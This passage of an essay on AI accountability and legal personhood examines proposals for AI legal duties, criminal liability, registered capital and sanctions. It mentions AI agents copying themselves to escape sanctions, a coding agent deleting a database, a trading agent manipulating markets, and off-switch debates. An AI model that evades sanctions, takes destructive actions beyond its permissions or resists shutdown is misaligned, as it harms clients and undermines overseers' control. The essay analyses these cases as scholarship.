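This exchange has all three of Bovens's phases: a report, questions and a judgement. To take part, the robot must have recorded what information it had, which options it considered and why it chose one of them. It must also select what to report, because a human operator could not read the whole record. A robot that records a rule when applying it can give its actual reason more reliably than a language model that composes an explanation afterwards. But Cranefield and Oren also suggest using language models to help with debates and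 judgements, which would revive some of the doubts about made-up explanations.

The paper distinguishes sanctions from other remedies. An agent may be sanctioned if it is judged liable, but changes may be ordered even when nobody is liable. For example, a tribunal might tell a contractor who followed every safety rule to adopt additional ones. No robot in the earthquake story receives a sanction. Several mapping drones later fail because the operator has postponed their maintenance, and the inquiry finds that he should have consulted a technician. The operator, a human, is the only participant found at fault.

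### Legal duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break at least the most important laws, even when users tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their users whenever they expected to get away with it.

The proposal has a legal difficulty, because laws impose duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling an AI agent to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore create a category of *legal actors*, which have legal duties and whose actions the law treats as their own, whether or not they have rights. They argue that an agent qualifies if it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour accordingly. They think it would be reasonable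 to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to do so and could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it.

A simpler approach would treat an AI agent as breaking the law when it does something that would be illegal for a human. O'Keefe objects that agents may soon do things that no human can, such as delegating work to copies of themselves, and that judges would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. This approach also could not handle laws written only for AI. Finally, an employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a legal wrong, so O'Keefe argues that AI agents need duties they can breach if courts are to apply the same rule to their users. Giving an agent duties could therefore make it easier to hold a human liable.

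This resembles Gardner's view that norms bind only those whom they can guide. An agent that can treat a law as a reason can violate that law, but it is doubtful that an agent can violate a law if it can only predict how a court would rule. Either way, having a duty is only part of being accountable. O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on good design and on penalties for the people who build or use AI henchmen, so an AI legal actor could breach its duty without having to answer to anyone. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for legal actors in Spain's "entities without legal personality" but doubts that developers can ensure that an agent keeps obeying the law.

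### Criminal punishment

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy went further in "The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities" (2010). He describes three ways in which a crime involving an AI system could lead to a conviction. A court could treat the system as an innocent instrument, like a child whom an adult sends to steal, and convict the person who used it. It could convict a programmer or user who should have foreseen the crime. Or it could convict the system itself. His argument for this last possibility runs roughly as follows:

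1. Criminal liability requires only a prohibited act and whatever mental state the offence specifies, such as knowledge or intent.
2. An AI system can perform the act, for example by moving a robot's arm.
3. It can have the mental state, because it can take in facts and pursue a goal.
4. So an AI system can be criminally liable.

Hallevy also adapts the usual criminal sentences to AI systems. Deletion would replace the death penalty, a period out of use would replace imprisonment, and the system could do community service by working for the public.

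The first premise leaves out responsible agency. A nine-year-old can take a bicycle and intend to steal it, but an English court cannot convict the child. Hallevy would allow AI systems some defences, including one similar to insanity for a system that malfunctions. But a system can work exactly as its developers intended and still be unable to recognise moral reasons. Convicting it would mean condemning it for disregarding reasons it could not understand.

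Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch are more cautious in "Punishing Artificial Intelligence" (2019). They think convicting an AI system could have some benefits, because it would express condemnation on behalf of victims and might make developers more careful. They also point out that courts already attribute guilty states of mind to companies. But they conclude that governments would do better to make moderate changes to the criminal and civil law that applies to people, since punishing AI would have substantial drawbacks.

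In "Hard AI Crime" (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor consider sanctions for AI systems that do not depend on guilt. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. They argue that nobody can legitimately be punished for this, but that sanctions could still deter such agents, which would count the sanctions as costs. Bentham also justified punishment by deterrence, but he regarded all punishment as an evil because of the suffering it causes, which is absent here. The approach might work well for an agent that maximises profit, although a penalty that the agent treats only as a cost is hard to distinguish from a price.

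Punishing machines might also satisfy the many people who say in experiments that they want it, as hanging the sow at Savigny may have satisfied a similar urge. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) assumes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible and argues that we should resist the urge to retaliate and should instead seek justice in ways that may not involve punishment.

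### The comparison with companies

People who favour legal status for AI often point out that a company is already a legal person, although it has no mind apart from the minds of its staff. It can own property and sign contracts, and courts can fine it. They argue that if this works for companies, it could work for AI agents.

Fining a company works partly because the fine hurts people. Shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, so they have reasons to change what the company does. If a court took $50,000 from an AI agent that nobody owned, the loss would influence the agent only if the money served the agent's aims. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) doubts that a fine or the threat of being switched off would affect an AI system the way penalties affect people, but he adds that we do not yet know how to answer that question.

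*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving private-law rights, such as the right to own property, to future AI systems that pursue long-term goals of their own, which may conflict with human goals. As Leibo and colleagues explain the argument, owning property gives a system something to lose, so it can be deterred just as a company can. This is plausible for a system whose goals last for years, but it doesn't apply to a coding agent whose session ends minutes after it deletes a database.

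*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that legal responsibility remains tied to identifiable human beings even when a company is a separate legal person. Some legal scholars think existing law already lets people loosen that tie. Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that the founders of an American limited liability company could write an operating agreement that gives legal effect to an algorithm's decisions, so that software would in practice direct the company. Lynn LoPucki warned two years later that such companies could escape effective regulation.

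A proposal in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, would create a legal form for this purpose, called the artificial intelligence company. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued through its own legal entity, within a supervised test programme. Supporters argued in Fortune (2026) that this would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". That would help victims only if the company had enough money to pay them.

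### When registered capital falls short

Suppose a company runs 40 AI agents that manage data for other businesses. Each agent has a 1 per cent chance per year of destroying data worth $2 million, so the expected harm is $20,000 per agent a year. Better checks would reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent and cost $5,000 per agent a year. They are well worth the cost because they would prevent $16,000 of expected harm per agent each year.

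Now suppose that each agent is a separate legal person with $50,000 of registered capital, and that this is the most the company can lose when an agent causes harm. A client whose data an agent destroys receives $50,000, or 2.5 per cent of the loss. The checks would save the company only 0.8 per cent of $50,000, or $400 a year, so a company that cared only about profit would not pay for them unless each agent had more than $625,000 of capital.

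The company's 40 deposits add up to $2 million, which would cover one accident in full if the agents shared the money. How much a victim receives therefore depends on how the company divides its agents among legal entities:

| Arrangement | Capital available after one accident | Share of the loss paid | Yearly saving from checks, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entity with 40 agents | $2,000,000 | 100% | About $16,000 |
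| Ten entities with 4 agents each | $200,000 | 10% | $1,600 |
| Forty entities with 1 agent each | $50,000 | 2.5% | $400 |

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this point in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can split their business among many entities with little money in each. Zucca finds that even entities with a few agents each keep most of the protection from liability, as the middle row illustrates.

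Compulsory insurance for the whole loss would solve this part of the problem. If premiums equalled the expected cost, the company would pay $20,000 a year per agent without the checks and $4,000 with them, so it would save money by paying for the checks. But insurance works best when accidents happen independently. If all 40 agents run on the same model, a single defect could make them all destroy data at once and cause $80 million of harm. Even the shared $2 million would cover only 2.5 per cent of that.

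Zucca argues that shared defects make the developer's incentives decisive, because only the developer can fix the model. To take enough care, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model cannot pay, which is $78 million in this example. Zucca contrasts this with the rule that lenders who sell on their loans through securitisation must retain at least 5 per cent of the risk, which would be $3.9 million here. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of possible years. A defect with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any year could fall outside that standard, in which case the rule would give nobody a reason to prevent it.

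Zucca proposes combining the liability of entities under common control, making developers liable for harm from defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital to pay for it, and judging capital rules partly by the incentives they create. These remedies seem right, but they apply to the people and companies behind the registered agent rather than to the agent itself. They don't help when an agent has no owner, though a developer might still be liable for a defect in its model.

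### Copies that escape a sanction

An agent could also avoid a sanction by copying itself and registering under a new name. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that companies run by AI could do this to keep their corporate rights while escaping accountability. Dishonest directors already do something similar when they close a company that owes money and open a "phoenix company" in its place. These directors keep the same face and fingerprints, but an agent's copy can start with no visible connection to the original.

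Leibo and colleagues suggest two ways to make escape harder. The first is to give every agent a permanent identity that it cannot sell and a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. Companies that supply AI models would check a register of sanctioned agents before serving anyone. The second is to let agents operate only within a network of supervisors and organisations that vouch for them. A copy would inherit the bad reputation of the agent that made it and need a supervisor willing to share the risk.

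Both methods depend on gatekeepers. An agent running on a downloaded model does not need a supplier's permission, although it might still need a bank or a customer that checks the register. Making supervisors and fellow agents share the consequences also comes close to collective punishment. There is no objection to this if the agents cannot be harmed, but a human supervisor who had monitored an agent carefully could reasonably call it unfair.

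### Whether people would escape blame or lose control

Brakel argues that AI personhood would shield companies from liability. A firm could let an AI entity take risks it would not take in its own name, then let the entity fail if things went wrong. Air Canada similarly tried to shift liability to its chatbot. In experiments, people sometimes hold humans less responsible when an AI system is involved.

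O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that recognising the agent as an actor describes this more accurately. They think developers and users should have a duty to ensure that the agent follows the law. This answers the objection if the agent's duties are *added* to those of the humans, as a baker's liability is added to her driver's, but it doesn't answer the objection to an entity with limited liability, whose purpose is partly to protect its owners.

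A more serious worry is that people would lose control of AI. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argue that almost any rights for AI, including companies run entirely by machines, would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They recommend that people keep control of every AI system, that these systems be registered, and that their decisions be readable in court.

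Leibo and colleagues could reply that their approach allows duties without political rights. But O'Keefe's case for legal actors gives the slippery-slope argument some support, because one advantage he cites is that a legislature could later grant such actors rights more easily. Registered capital also seems to require some right to own property. A registrar could avoid this by holding the money in escrow, but the agent would then have less to lose, which would weaken the deterrence that Salib and Goldstein hope for.

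Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply to the fear that rights would make it illegal to turn off a dangerous AI system. They argue that even if some future AI systems were natural persons under American law, with a right to continued existence, the law would allow a compulsory off-switch in almost every situation where safety required one. The switch would have to suspend the system reversibly, by saving its trained parameters and current state, since permanent deletion might violate its rights. This answers the legal worry well, but it does not address the possibility that AI systems would use money and lawyers to influence the law, which is closer to Hoel and Aguirre's concern.

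### Whether retraining and deletion are sanctions

Leibo and colleagues list four purposes that a sanction on an AI system could serve. It could deter other agents, satisfy people's desire for justice, remove a faulty system from use, or correct the system so that it does better. The last two could also apply to a car with bad brakes, which a mechanic can take off the road or repair.

A sanction is a burden imposed on someone in response to a violation. This suggests that a sanction, unlike a repair, would be inappropriate before any violation, and that its severity would depend on what the agent had done. Suppose a routine test shows that an agent tends to delete data without permission, before it has deleted anything that matters. If engineers would retrain it in the same way as an agent that had already destroyed a company's records, the retraining is a repair, because the destroyed records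 were only evidence of the defect.

The other test is whether the measure leaves the agent worse off. Retraining changes an agent's dispositions, but it leaves the agent worse off only if the agent has interests or aims that the change sets back. The rule change after the earthquake fails both tests. The operator applied it to all the robots, including those that had done nothing wrong, and it left none of them worse off.

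Deletion can look more like a punishment because it resembles death, but the resemblance is often superficial. Ending one session of a model that is running for thousands of other customers changes very little. A developer that withdraws a whole model because it is unsafe is recalling a product. But deletion can be a sanction on a company. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app maker, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed using customers' pictures. Everalbum lost something of value because of its own conduct, and nobody suggested that the models were at fault.

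Restricting access is harder to classify. Revoking the PocketOS agent's access to the database would be a precaution. If a registrar banned a trading agent for exactly six months for manipulating a market, and had announced the penalty in advance so that other agents would take it into account, the ban would have the form of a sanction. It would work as one only if the agents could anticipate the ban and had aims that it would frustrate. They would not need to feel anything, but they would have to respond to the threat itself. If engineers altered an agent so that it could no longer manipulate markets, it would be safer, but it would not have been deterred.

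### If the system can be harmed but is not responsible

A future AI system might, like a dog, be able to suffer but not to recognise moral reasons. Suppose the software that controls a care robot is like this, and the robot drops a patient. The hospital could take the robot out of service and have engineers correct the fault. But if a court sentenced the software to a month of distress, the engineers who carried out the sentence would wrong it, for the same reason that it would be wrong to torment a dog for biting someone.

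The argument from fairness therefore rules out sanctioning any AI system that can be harmed but is not responsible. Making AI systems capable of suffering so that sanctions would affect them would expose them to harm without making them responsible. Hoel and Aguirre instead recommend designing networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

Protective measures could still be justified, within limits like those of the quarantine model. The hospital would have to choose the least harmful measure that kept patients safe. Alexander and Simon's preference for suspension over deletion fits this principle, although they are writing about systems that would have the rights of persons. When nobody knows whether a system can be harmed, saving its state before switching it off is usually an easy precaution, and it also preserves evidence for an inquiry.

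O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main historical example of beings with legal duties but no rights is enslaved people, and they reject slave codes as a model. They also leave open whether an AI system could have interests that the law ought to protect. If one did, giving it duties but no protection would be hard to defend, whether or not it was a responsible agent.

### Laws and bills on AI personhood

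No country appears to treat an AI system as a legal person in its own right. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) found that AI systems were objects rather than subjects of the law wherever the law had addressed the question, and *Law at the Speed of AI* reported in November 2026 that no AI system had yet received legal personhood. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. It abandoned the idea in 2020, stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

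Hoel and Aguirre count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Idaho and Utah have such laws. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September 2026 that would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be a shield from criminal liability (James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, explains that the bill is meant to stop people from avoiding criminal responsibility just because they used AI to carry out a crime.

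The Delaware proposal is not yet law either. The June 2026 draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The state was still considering the proposal in mid-November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

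Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a similar idea of "non-human corporations" in June 2026 but conceded that it involved real risks. American voters seem unlikely to welcome AI personhood. Brakel cites a poll from the same month in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

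Delaware would give legal personality to a company run by an AI agent, but not to the agent itself. A state could therefore ban AI personhood and still permit such companies, unless the ban also covered them.

### Accountability or control

Criminal punishment is the only one of these proposals that aims at accountability in the moral sense, because a conviction condemns the offender. Today's AI agents meet too few of the conditions of responsibility for condemnation to be fitting. Hallevy's proposal would become more defensible if a future system could recognise moral reasons and act on them. Even then, Nerantzi and Sartor's sanctions would not be moral accountability, because they do not condemn anyone.

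Leibo and colleagues' registered agents could be accountable in the institutional sense, with a court or registrar as the forum. An agent like Cranefield and Oren's robots could give the explanation that Bovens requires, and legal duties like those that O'Keefe and colleagues propose could oblige it to do so. The consequences would also have to matter to the agent's own aims, as losing its registration might for a trading agent that needs it to continue trading. If an agent has no lasting aims, taking its registered capital only compensates victims and doesn't hold the agent accountable, just as a maritime court doesn't hold a ship accountable by selling it to pay its owner's debts.

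The Delaware company would be institutionally accountable in much the same way as any other company, but that accountability would belong to the company, not to the AI agent that runs it. Retraining, safety restrictions and most deletions are forms of control. They may protect people better than any sanction would, but they do not make anyone answer for what happened. If PocketOS revoked its coding agent's access and told customers that this held the agent accountable, their data might be safer, but they would still be waiting for someone to explain the lost bookings and pay for them.
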